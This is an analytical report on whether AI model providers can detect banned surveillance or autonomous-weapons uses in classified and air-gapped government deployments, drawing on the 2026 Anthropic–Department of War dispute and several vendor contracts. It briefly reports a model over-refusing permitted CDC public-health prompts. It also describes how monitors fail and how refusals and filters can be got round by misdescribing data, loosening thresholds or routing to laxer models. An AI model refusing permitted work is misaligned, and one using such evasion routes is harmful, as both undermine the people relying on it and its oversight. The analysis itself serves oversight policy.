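# Can AI model providers detect prohibited uses in classified or air-gapped deployments?

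## What it means to detect a prohibited use

A provider is a company that trains a large AI model and supplies it directly or through a partner. It bans some uses of the model in its usage policy, the contract terms on what a customer may not do. In government work, most of the argument is over two bans, one on mass surveillance of a population and one on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The provider has some means of checking what ordinary customers do, since their requests usually run through systems it can monitor. But some government customers run the same models on secret networks that the provider cannot reach, and it is not obvious how the provider would learn that someone there had broken a ban.

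The question became urgent in early 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's name since September 2025) clashed over usage restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they began discussing in fall 2025 whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform for its own staff. The Department demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Department's terms, or he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario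 Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and Hegseth carried out the threat. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own deal with the Department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) accepts "all lawful purposes" but lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI said its setup would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

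Amodei disagreed, rating such safeguards in military use "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in a leaked memo quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The disagreement has continued even though Anthropic has lost its place on the networks. In May, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, that would deploy there for "lawful operational use". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in July that the Department had given Congress and the public no meaningful account of the guardrails in those contracts. By September, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to a Pentagon official cited in Vincent's (2026) *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Litigation over the designation was still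 running in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### How a model reaches a government user

A cloud company that hosts the model and a contractor that builds it into a product often sit between the provider and the person using it. The Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, this way since March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including Palantir, the data company behind the military's Maven system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it hands the model to the Department or to a prime contractor. Cloud companies and the Department then test the model before anyone may use it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The deployed model does not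 change afterwards. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the testing starts again.

A long chain can also change which rules apply. TechRadar reported that in 2023 OpenAI's terms barred military use, but the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models through a contract with Microsoft, whose Azure OpenAI service did not have the same policies. A provider looking for breaches of its policy would first have had to determine whether the policy applied to that customer.

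OpenAI's 2026 agreement shortens the chain. The company deploys only through the cloud, keeps control of its safety stack (the classifiers, filters and monitoring that operate outside the model itself), and sends engineers with security clearances to work alongside the customer. A classifier is a program, often a smaller model, that scores requests or answers for signs of a forbidden use. It is unclear how much of this was settled at signing. Days later, OpenAI's national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the parties were still negotiating the terms of the safeguards, according to The Decoder.

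*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers that the government released under a freedom of information lawsuit. They cover four deals from July 2025, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. All four contain an "information sharing" provision for a two-way exchange of data. The companies built prototypes under these deals, and the prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. The exchange could in principle carry evidence of misuse back to the companies, but the papers are heavily redacted, and a clause on cooperation is much weaker than a right to monitor.

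The US government classifies sensitive information as confidential, secret or top secret, as DW explains, and the Pentagon rates its computing environments by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified work. Level 6 handles secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official label, according to Breaking Defense (2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT to the unclassified side of GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, after months of security testing. How much a provider can see in one of these environments is therefore a poor guide to how much it can see in another.

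"Classified" and "air-gapped" often appear together but describe different barriers. Classification limits who may see the data. A classified network can still span many buildings and include a large cloud data centre, and a provider with cleared staff inside might monitor its model there. An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside, so data enters or leaves only by controlled transfer, such as on a disk that someone inspects and carries across. A model can also run at the edge, on a device in the field such as a vehicle or a drone, which may spend long periods without a connection.

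### Detection, prevention, verification, proof and enforcement

Detection means that the provider, or a monitor it trusts, learns of a prohibited use with enough confidence to open an inquiry. Public argument about the Pentagon contracts tends to confuse detection with four other things. Prevention stops the use from happening, most simply because the model refuses. Verification shows that no violation occurred. Proof is evidence strong enough to justify accusing a customer. Enforcement is the provider's response, which in practice mostly means ending the service.

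In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a government agency loads a file of phone locations bought from a data broker and asks a model to reconstruct the daily movements of everyone in an American city. The usage policy forbids this use.

When a model refuses a prohibited request, the provider may not detect the attempt, because the refusal appears only on the analyst's screen. Even a count of refusals would tell the provider little, because models also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025, the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using it for public health work, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to get the model to answer. A refusal can also fail to withhold the prohibited help. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a study of how the chatbot handles surveillance requests, found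 answers that combined the language of refusal with usable operational content. Customers also negotiate over refusals. According to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the Pentagon asked OpenAI in a contract document for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

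If the model answers a request while a background monitor gives the request a high risk score, someone who reads that score has detection without prevention. Claude Gov has roughly this kind of monitor. It records scores but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. There can be good reasons to separate the two functions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a tool for finding unapproved AI agents on company computers. The tool leaves out blocking by design, partly because blocking without visibility pushes people towards channels that are harder to see.

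A high score is not proof. The analyst may say that the file was synthetic test data, that the city was abroad, or that a court had approved the search, and the provider may have no way to check. If a colleague of the analyst leaked a memo describing the whole project, the provider would have proof even though its monitoring had detected nothing. It might still be unable to stop the use. Anthropic has no means of shutting down a deployed Claude Gov model, so the model could keep running after Anthropic canceled the contract. OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is also termination. A provider can also end service without a violation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong vendor, although nobody had accused the Department of breaking the policy.

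Verification is the most demanding standard because it concerns everything the customer did. If inspectors could establish that the agency's model never had access to any data about Americans, they would verify compliance without there being any violation to detect. The absence of alarms from a monitor is much weaker evidence. Suppose the provider thinks there is a one in ten chance that a customer is breaking the ban, and its monitor would catch half of all such violations and never raises a false alarm. A year without an alarm lowers that chance to about one in nineteen. If the monitor receives no data, the chance stays at one in ten. OpenAI says in its statement that "running and updating classifiers" is part of how it will verify its red lines, but it doesn't estimate what share of violations those classifiers would catch. Without that estimate, classifiers alone don't justify the claim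 that it can verify compliance.

### The four conditions

For a provider to detect a prohibited use through monitoring, four conditions have to hold together:

1. A signal of the use reaches the provider or a monitor it trusts.
2. The signal separates prohibited use from permitted use.
3. False alarms are few enough to investigate.
4. Someone has permission to look.

Detection requires a signal, and many classified deployments don't give the provider one. The analyst's request is text on a machine that the agency or its contractor controls. Unless a copy, a score or at least a usage record reaches someone who answers to the provider, even the best classifier can't help the provider detect a prohibited use. A cloud host or an inspector could do the monitoring instead of the provider, if the provider had grounds to trust their reports.

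It is hard to tell prohibited from permitted use because the bans concern end use, the purpose a model's output finally serves, while a monitor mostly sees text. A request to label the vehicles in an aerial photograph reads the same whether an officer will study the answer or a weapon will use it to fire. Amodei wrote in the leaked memo that a model lacks information on whether a human is in the loop or whether its data describes Americans or foreigners, and that users can often get round a refusal by misdescribing the data. Surveillance is also hard to detect because its raw material is scattered and individually harmless, such as a location or a purchase. Fortune (2026) reported that the legality of analysing such data about Americans on a large scale is unclear, so a monitor has no agreed legal standard to apply. The amended wording of OpenAI's agreement narrows the ban further, to "deliberate"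 tracking, and prompts seldom show intent.

Even a monitor that distinguishes permitted from prohibited uses fairly well can flag more prompts than its operators can review. The Department said that staff on its AI platform had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand of ten million permitted prompts, someone would have to rule out 10,000 false positives one by one. If it also flagged one prohibited use that looked like the rest, a team with time to read 500 flags would have about a 5 percent chance of finding it. False alerts also reduce analysts' and users' trust, which is why *Detecting Shadow AI* lists precision among its basic requirements.

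A reviewer needs permission as well as technical access. To learn why the analyst's request scored so high, the reviewer has to read it, and probably the file behind it, which on a classified network requires a clearance and the customer's consent. Even asking questions can count against a provider. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, wrote a memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. One reason he gave was that the company's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. The questioning consisted of a remark by one Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had already told the Department that the company had no objection to that use.

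Detection fails if any one of the conditions fails. The chance of catching a given violation is the product of four probabilities: that a signal arrives, that the monitor flags it, that a reviewer opens the flag, and that the reviewer is allowed to see enough to settle the matter, each assuming that the step before it succeeded. Four steps at 90 percent give about 66 percent. If the third step drops to 5 percent, as with the overloaded team in the earlier example, the total falls below 4 percent, and it could not exceed 5 percent even if the other three steps never failed. Improving one step can also weaken another. A provider that sets its classifier to flag more requests will miss fewer violations but give its reviewers more flags to check. Fuller logs give the monitor more information, but they also expose more secret material to the reviewers, which makes a government customer less likely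 to grant them access.

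## What a provider can see in each kind of deployment

Whether a provider can see signs of misuse depends mostly on whose machines the model runs on and who may read their records. A running model can produce four kinds of record: the text of prompts and answers; logs that link that text to a user, a time and any attached files; usage volumes, such as requests per day; and classifier scores, which rate each request for signs of prohibited use.

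A reviewer with the prompts can at least try to judge what a user was doing, while someone who has only the volumes can see only that something has changed. Staff wrote tens of millions of prompts on GenAI.mil in five months. If that came to 20 million, or 4 million a month, a project that ran one request for each of a million city residents would raise a month's total by a quarter, and so would a project that ran one for each of a million captured documents to translate them.

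### From the commercial service to a device in the field

Providers see most on their ordinary commercial service, where the customer's software sends requests through an API (application programming interface) to a model that the provider or its cloud partner runs. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's classifiers are themselves prompted or fine-tuned Claude models. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of harm. When one detects something, Anthropic can adjust how Claude interprets the prompt, which can change the answer immediately. The company also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, but only on the products it runs itself. Coverage can therefore narrow when a customer uses the model through another company's product, even if no secrecy rules apply.

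Some business customers negotiate API access with no data retention, which means the provider deletes prompts and answers once the model has responded. The text still passes through the provider's machines, so a classifier can score it and block it. But a reviewer who later wants to know why an account scored high can't read the text behind the score. The provider also can't detect a pattern that builds up over weeks, unless the contract lets it keep the scores.

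On a government network, the records are kept on the customer's side. A provider can still run its own safety software there to score text, but only authorised people can access the scores and the text they are based on. If a partner or the customer runs everything, the provider has no software of its own to monitor the model.

The model, the classifiers and every update reach air-gapped machines by controlled transfer, and information could leave the same way. For example, a customer might agree to send the provider a monthly count showing that the classifiers flagged 300 of two million requests. The provider couldn't read the flagged requests and would have to trust the customer that the count was complete. Microsoft has said that it cannot see how customers use even its ordinary software on their own servers.

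Edge devices are even harder to monitor. A classifier on a drone has to share memory and power with the main model. The device may overwrite its logs, or an enemy may destroy the device and the logs with it. If the device comes back, the military unit that operates it downloads whatever logs remain.

Contracts can change many of these details, but the location and control of the machines set the defaults:

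| Setting | Who holds prompts and logs | Who holds usage volumes | Who holds classifier scores | Who can update the classifiers | What can reach the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial API | Provider, and any cloud host | Provider | Provider | Provider, at any time | Everything the customer sends to the model |
| API with no data retention | Customer; provider only while the model answers | Provider | Provider, if the contract allows | Provider, at any time | Live text, then counts and perhaps scores |
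| Government cloud, safety stack run by the provider | Customer and cloud host; provider's authorised staff if the contract allows | Customer and host, perhaps provider | Depends on the contract | Provider, probably after the customer's security checks | Whatever its authorised staff may read and pass on |
| Classified cloud run by a partner (Claude Gov) | Customer or partner | Customer or partner | Customer or partner | Customer or partner | Whatever the customer or partner reports |
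| Air-gapped machines | Customer | Customer | Customer, if it installs a classifier | Customer, using files from the provider | Files that the customer inspects and releases |
| Edge device | The device, then the customer | The device, then the customer | Customer, if the device has room for a classifier | Customer, when it can reach the device | Whatever the customer passes on later |

A provider loses the most visibility when it stops running the monitor. Secrecy alone does not cause this loss, since a provider may run the monitor in one classified cloud but not in another that is equally secret. Claude Gov and OpenAI's 2026 agreement differ in this respect, at least as the two companies describe them.

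### What the court record shows about Claude Gov

Anthropic's lawsuits have produced unusually detailed evidence about one classified deployment. US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude through Palantir since November 2024, according to a March 2026 court ruling copied in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what Anthropic could see once the Department was running Claude Gov in its order of August 27, 2026, and listed these facts as undisputed.

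The court confirmed that Claude Gov's "limited monitoring safeguard" records risk scores but cannot intervene, and that Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic cannot view the Department's prompts either, and once a model is deployed, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

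So someone is collecting a signal, or could be. The Department or a contractor presumably holds the scores, and the company that wrote the policy cannot access them. The scores might also be hard to interpret, because by January 2026 the version of the policy for the Department's suppliers already permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. A prompt that looked alarming on the commercial service could be routine work here.

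Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April in a parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington, goes further, stating that after deployment the company "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". (Probes are programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its text.) Anthropic said it has no back door or remote kill switch, and its staff cannot log in to a Department system to change or disable a running model. In practice, the company said, it can influence the model's behavior for the Department only before the model goes into operation.

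Much of this evidence comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work. The company had a motive to stress how little access it had, because the government was calling it a potential saboteur and it would struggle to sabotage a system it couldn't reach. But the Department controls the networks and had strong reason to produce contrary evidence. Instead, its case moved closer to Anthropic's account. On March 17, Under Secretary Emil Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leadership would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, he dropped that claim in his next declaration and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the time of the August order, government lawyers were arguing that real-time access to the deployed model was not the Department's "true concern". Anthropic's lack of access is hard to doubt because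 two parties with opposite interests ended up agreeing on it.

Michael argued in one declaration that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, and he referred to Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Department could give such engineers access, and that they would work under its oversight and direction. The company itself held a Top Secret facility clearance, which it had received after 18 months of vetting. But a clearance only makes people eligible to see secret material. They would still need a login to the customer's logs and permission to search them on their employer's behalf.

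Anthropic has some influence over how its models are used on networks it cannot see, because the restrictions it trains into a model stay in place wherever the model is deployed. In its September 2026 opinion, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. But Anthropic receives no data about a refusal that happens on a classified network.

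The remaining source of information is people. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Department call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception to a red line. He treated this as a demand for a role in approving operations, which Anthropic denies ever seeking. Such calls would have informed Anthropic about use only if the customer was trying to comply. Without some way to learn about use, even the company's reassurances are weak evidence. Amodei told the Department that he knew of no case in which the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation, but a chief executive who cannot see the prompts would not necessarily know of one.

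### OpenAI's safety stack on a classified network

OpenAI contrasted its February 2026 agreement with deals in which other companies "relied primarily on usage policies". It says it can "independently verify" its red lines because the deployment is cloud-only, it controls the safety stack, and it keeps cleared staff "in the loop". If this description is accurate, OpenAI runs its own monitoring software next to the model and can change it, neither of which Anthropic could do.

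Whether this amounts to verification depends on who reviews the classifier's scores and whom they can tell. Suppose the analyst with the file of phone locations works on a secret network, and OpenAI's classifier gives the request a high score. The score, the prompt and the file are all on that network. If a Department employee reviews the alert, OpenAI depends on its customer to report itself, much as Anthropic did. If a cleared OpenAI employee reviews it, the company has its own source of information, provided the employee's clearance covers the material and the contract allows them to open it. The employee would then need permission to tell someone who can act, and the executives who would decide whether to end the contract may have no clearance.

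OpenAI does not say in its statement who reads the logs, at what level of classification, or what an employee who found a violation could report to the company. It says that cleared engineers will be "helping the government" and cleared researchers will "help improve systems over time", which are different duties from auditing. Having these staff in the loop can hardly mean that they read every prompt, because at the volume assumed earlier for GenAI.mil there would be more than 130,000 a day.

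The word "independently" raises another difficulty, because OpenAI's classifiers run inside an environment that serves the customer. A lack of alerts is reassuring only if OpenAI knows that every request passes through the classifiers and that nobody has disabled or altered them. Full discretion over the design of a safety stack doesn't establish that. One way to check is remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a statement identifying the software it is running.

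Software updates are also a problem. By the summer, the government's case against Anthropic rested on the danger that a supplier might send the Department a "poisoned" new version of its model. The appeals court's majority wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). OpenAI's safeguard relies on sending updated software into the same kind of network, and a classifier that can block answers could also interrupt an operation. If the Department tests every classifier update as thoroughly as it tests a new Claude model, the classifiers may lag behind the uses they are meant to catch. If it installs the updates without that testing, it gives OpenAI a kind of access that it considered dangerous for Anthropic to have.

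The amended agreement also excludes some of the users who matter most for surveillance. According to OpenAI, the Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. This leaves OpenAI fewer prohibited uses to look for. But to notice if one of these agencies used the service anyway, OpenAI would need logs that show each user's agency, and those logs would not reveal that an officer elsewhere in the Department had run a request for a colleague at the NSA.

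The details that have emerged since the signing concern control more than visibility. In April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it retained "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. This repeats the original promise and does not show that anyone at the company has read an alert from a classified network. The Department also planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff, where the parties could agree on rules for access to logs. It is reasonable to believe that OpenAI can run a monitor on the network, but it is too early to accept that the company can verify compliance with its red lines.

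### Whether cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI says its red line against fully autonomous weapons holds because such weapons would require edge deployment, and its contract covers only the cloud. If the model never runs on a weapon, the company does not have to detect its use in one. When OpenAI explains why its models cannot serve mass surveillance, it cites the safety stack, the contract and existing law, but not the cloud-only restriction. That omission makes sense, because the analysis of population records would run in a data centre, which the restriction allows.

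The argument is strongest for weapons that have to act within a fraction of a second or without a radio link. A system that shoots down incoming missiles has no time to query a large remote model, and a drone can't get targeting decisions from the cloud once an enemy jams its connection. Militaries want onboard autonomy largely for these situations, and a cloud-only contract does keep OpenAI's models out of them.

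A fully autonomous weapon doesn't necessarily need the model on board. The Court of Appeals described how Claude could be used in lethal autonomous warfare to identify an object as a military target, determine that the conditions for an attack were met, and launch a strike. A computer far from the weapon could perform all three steps. Militaries already fly armed drones by satellite from other continents. Sending an image through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, and returning a command the same way covers roughly 144,000 kilometres, which takes light about half a second. If the model takes another two and a half seconds to answer, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour has moved 50 metres. The delay matters for a moving car, though the weapon's own seeker could make up the difference, but not for a parked launcher or a building.

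The work can also be divided. A model in the cloud could choose targets from the morning's images and produce a list of coordinates, which another program loads into weapons that fly without any connection. Or a large model at a command post could interpret a commander's spoken orders to a drone swarm while small programs on the drones handle the flying, with no language model on any drone. There is military demand for such systems. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

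The contract wording does not close this gap. The passage that OpenAI published bars the Department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. It also requires rigorous testing of any AI used in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems before deployment. The clause does not prove that cloud models can direct weapons, because careful lawyers may prohibit something the technology already prevents. But it is weaker than OpenAI's public red line, which rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether.

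Cloud-only deployment has the more modest advantage of keeping requests where a classifier could examine them and where OpenAI could replace an outdated classifier without waiting for a vehicle to return to base. OpenAI would still need to learn whether a person reviewed the model's answer before it reached the weapon, and any such review may take place in software OpenAI does not run.

### What Google and the other suppliers agreed to

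Google accepted terms that give it less control over its filters. On April 27, it amended an existing Pentagon contract to put its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to China's state broadcaster CGTN (2026), citing the technology news site The Information. The parties agree that the system "should not" carry out mass surveillance at home or help autonomous weapons, for example by choosing their targets, without "appropriate human oversight and control". Google gets no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

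Tom's Hardware and Axios also reported the term on filters, but both accounts trace back to The Information, so they add little independent support. Axios separately confirmed with its own source that the deal allowed all lawful use. In a public statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google described itself as one of a group providing "AI services and infrastructure in support of national security".

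The wording on prohibited uses is loose. It uses "should not", which is weaker than "shall not", and its condition about human oversight can be read as applying to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, a surveillance programme with a responsible officer in charge might comply. A monitor would then have to determine how much oversight there was, which is harder than recognising surveillance.

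The filter clause matters more for detection. If the customer can have a filter loosened, fewer alerts don't necessarily mean fewer suspicious requests. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 requests a month for bulk searches on named people, and the government asks Google to raise the threshold because most of them are legitimate. The next month brings 100 flags. Google might not receive that number, and even if it did, it couldn't tell from the number alone whether the other 900 were false alarms. As OpenAI describes its own terms, it could refuse the change and keep the old threshold for comparison.

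The clause does have one useful side effect for Google. Google's engineers need some description of what a filter is interfering with before they can adjust it, and they would learn something about the customer's plans from a request to stop flagging lists of names with phone locations. Such a request wouldn't be evidence of a violation, since plenty of foreign intelligence work involves these lists, but they could ask about it if they felt free to. A provider in Anthropic's position would learn nothing when a customer or partner changed its own monitoring settings.

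xAI has also given the Pentagon broad access for classified work, according to Tom's Hardware. The standard for all eight companies in the Department's May announcement is "lawful operational use", which does not specify who reads logs or who may change a filter.

A cloud company that hosts a model, such as Microsoft or Amazon, can measure how much computing time a customer uses without reading any prompts, which a company that only supplies the model may be unable to do. The host's contract may forbid it to share that figure with the company that trained the model. If the same company trains the model and runs the cloud, as Google can, it does not depend on another firm for the usage records it needs to enforce its usage policy, but the customer's rules still restrict its access to them. This advantage disappears on machines that the customer operates.

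When a customer uses several suppliers, each one can learn less. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said of the Google deal that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. A customer with several models on the same network can send a request to the one with the loosest filters. The provider with the strictest monitoring would see, at most, a small drop in its own traffic.

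## Whether surveillance or targeting can be recognised from the text

Even a provider that could read every prompt and answer on a classified network would still have to work out which requests served a prohibited use. Whether a use is prohibited depends partly on the user's intention, the law, and what happens after the model answers, and users rarely have a reason to include any of that in a prompt.

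### The wording of the bans

OpenAI published its contract language on surveillance in two stages. The February 28 version requires the Department to comply with listed authorities, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, when it handles private information for intelligence work. It prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The prohibition is therefore only as strict as those authorities, which may not be very strict. Two days earlier, Amodei had pointed out that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.

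The March 2 amendment deals with such purchases. According to OpenAI, the Department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons or nationals. Under the contract, this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". In one way this is stricter than OpenAI's public red line, which covers only mass surveillance, because it appears to protect even a single American. But the amendment opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which gives a government lawyer some room to argue that lawful analysis of purchased data is still allowed.

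A monitor would have trouble judging most of the important words from the text. "Intentionally" and "deliberate" describe a state of mind. The Decoder reported that lawyers had told the Financial Times such terms could leave the government free to surveil Americans "incidentally". Intelligence law already has a similar gap. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, notes that US agencies may process citizens' data that they collected incidentally, which can happen when an American phones a foreigner whose line an agency is tapping. "U.S. person" is a legal status that covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, so it includes an American student in Cairo but not a French tourist in Chicago.

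Anthropic's full contract language is not public. In his February statement, Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. He accepted partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, as well as lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. He did not say how many people must be monitored for surveillance to count as "mass".

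Amodei wrote in his leaked memo that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a reference to "analysis of bulk acquired data". That phrase would have given a monitor something more concrete to look for, because a ban on analysing a type of data doesn't require anyone to judge the analyst's intention. The monitor would still need to know where the data came from.

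The two companies' wording also differs on unintended surveillance. Anthropic told the Department that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. OpenAI's amended clause would probably not cover that, because the surveillance would not be intentional.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the usual reference for weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and could stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and prioritise potential targets, provided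 the operator decides which ones to attack. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on procedure as well as technology. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. The same drone running the same software could therefore be autonomous under one set of orders and semi-autonomous under another. The operator's choice of target can also become ambiguous. If a commander sends a swarm after a tank formation and the tanks scatter before it arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may pursue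 them individually.

OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, and the Directive has no such general requirement. The Directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sends many autonomous weapons to senior officials for approval. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. Amodei seems to have made the same mistake in his memo. According to The Decoder, he described the Pentagon's policy as requiring a human in the loop and worried that Hegseth could change it unilaterally. If no other law or policy requires human control of a particular weapon, OpenAI's clause doesn't prohibit the model from directing it. A monitor would therefore need legal advice to recognise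 a violation.

The policy is also under revision. On June 5, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how he would reduce the risks if a revision limited operators' ability to exercise judgment. OpenAI says its contract holds the Department to laws and policies as they stood at signing. In the passage it published, however, the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", and the Directive's date appears in a different sentence, about testing.

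### Three requests that could be permitted or prohibited

In each row of this table, the wording of the request is the same in both settings.

| Request | Permitted setting | Prohibited setting | Missing fact | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate 400 intercepted calls and summarise the speakers' plans | Foreign officers abroad, recorded for foreign intelligence | Americans at home, recorded to follow their political activity | The speakers' nationality; the legal authority for the interception | The collecting agency's file on each phone number, and any court order |
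| Match 300 names with phones in a purchased location file and list where each person goes | Suspected foreign agents in Washington, in a lawful counterintelligence case | American activists in Washington | The people's nationality; the legal authority; the source of the data | Immigration and case files, legal approvals, and the contract with the data broker |
| Rank the vehicles in aerial images by how likely each is to be a missile launcher, with coordinates | An officer studies the list and chooses what to attack | Software sends the top coordinates to a weapon, with no human review | Whether a person decides | The targeting software's settings and approval log, and the weapon's operating procedures |

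The language of a call is weak evidence of the speakers' nationality, since tens of millions of people in the United States speak Spanish at home. A transcript sometimes reveals nationality, for example if someone mentions a child's school in Ohio, but many calls are too short or too guarded for that. Some calls also involve both a foreigner and an American. If a foreign officer under lawful surveillance calls an American, translating the call is probably not "intentional" surveillance of the American, but it probably is if an analyst later searches the archive for everything the American said. That search might contain only a name, so it could look just like a search for the foreign officer.

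Location data is more revealing, because coordinates show the country and often the street. A monitor could tell from the coordinates that the phones were in Washington, but not who was carrying them. Names might not help, since a foreign agent and an American citizen can have similar ones. The source of the data is just as hard to identify, because once someone has cleaned it and loaded it into a table, the times and positions may look the same whether a broker sold them or a court ordered a company to hand them over. Under OpenAI's amendment, buying the data does not excuse deliberate tracking, but a court order might, depending on how the words "Consistent with applicable laws" are interpreted.

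Ranking objects in images is a normal military use of these models. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI 158 The Department of War* that identifying, selecting and prioritising targets was a central part of how the military used Claude in Maven. A monitor that flagged every such request would constantly flag permitted work.

Nationality and legal authority are usually settled before anyone writes the ranking request, even if the prompt omits them, but whether a person decides on the attack may not be settled until after the model has answered. An officer might review the lists every day for a month, then be ordered to let the software approve targets automatically, with no change to the prompts.

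The missing fact may still be in the Department's paperwork. The Directive calls for the Department to document why it decides that a weapon doesn't need senior review, including when it classes the weapon as semi-autonomous. But that documentation is for Department officials, and a model that ranks images in a data centre may not count as part of a "weapon system". According to Just Security, it is unclear how AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders would be classified under the Directive's definitions.

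### Amodei's argument about missing context

Amodei's leaked memo is best known for its insult, "safety theater", but it also gave a technical reason for doubting OpenAI's safeguards. The reported argument, with its unstated first premise added, runs as follows:

1. Whether a use is prohibited can depend on whom the data describes, how the customer obtained it, and whether a person reviews the output.
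2. A model does not know these things from the material it is given.
3. A user can give it false information about them, and it has no way to check.
4. So neither the model's refusals nor a classifier can reliably separate prohibited uses from permitted ones.

The first premise follows from the wording of the bans. The third is also hard to dispute, since an analyst only has to add, perhaps sincerely, that everyone in the file is foreign.

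If a permitted request and a prohibited one contain identical text, a classifier that reads only the text has to give them the same score. A more intelligent classifier would not help, because it could at most learn how often requests with that wording are violations. If two in every thousand were violations, the correct score would be 0.2 percent for each request, including the two violations.

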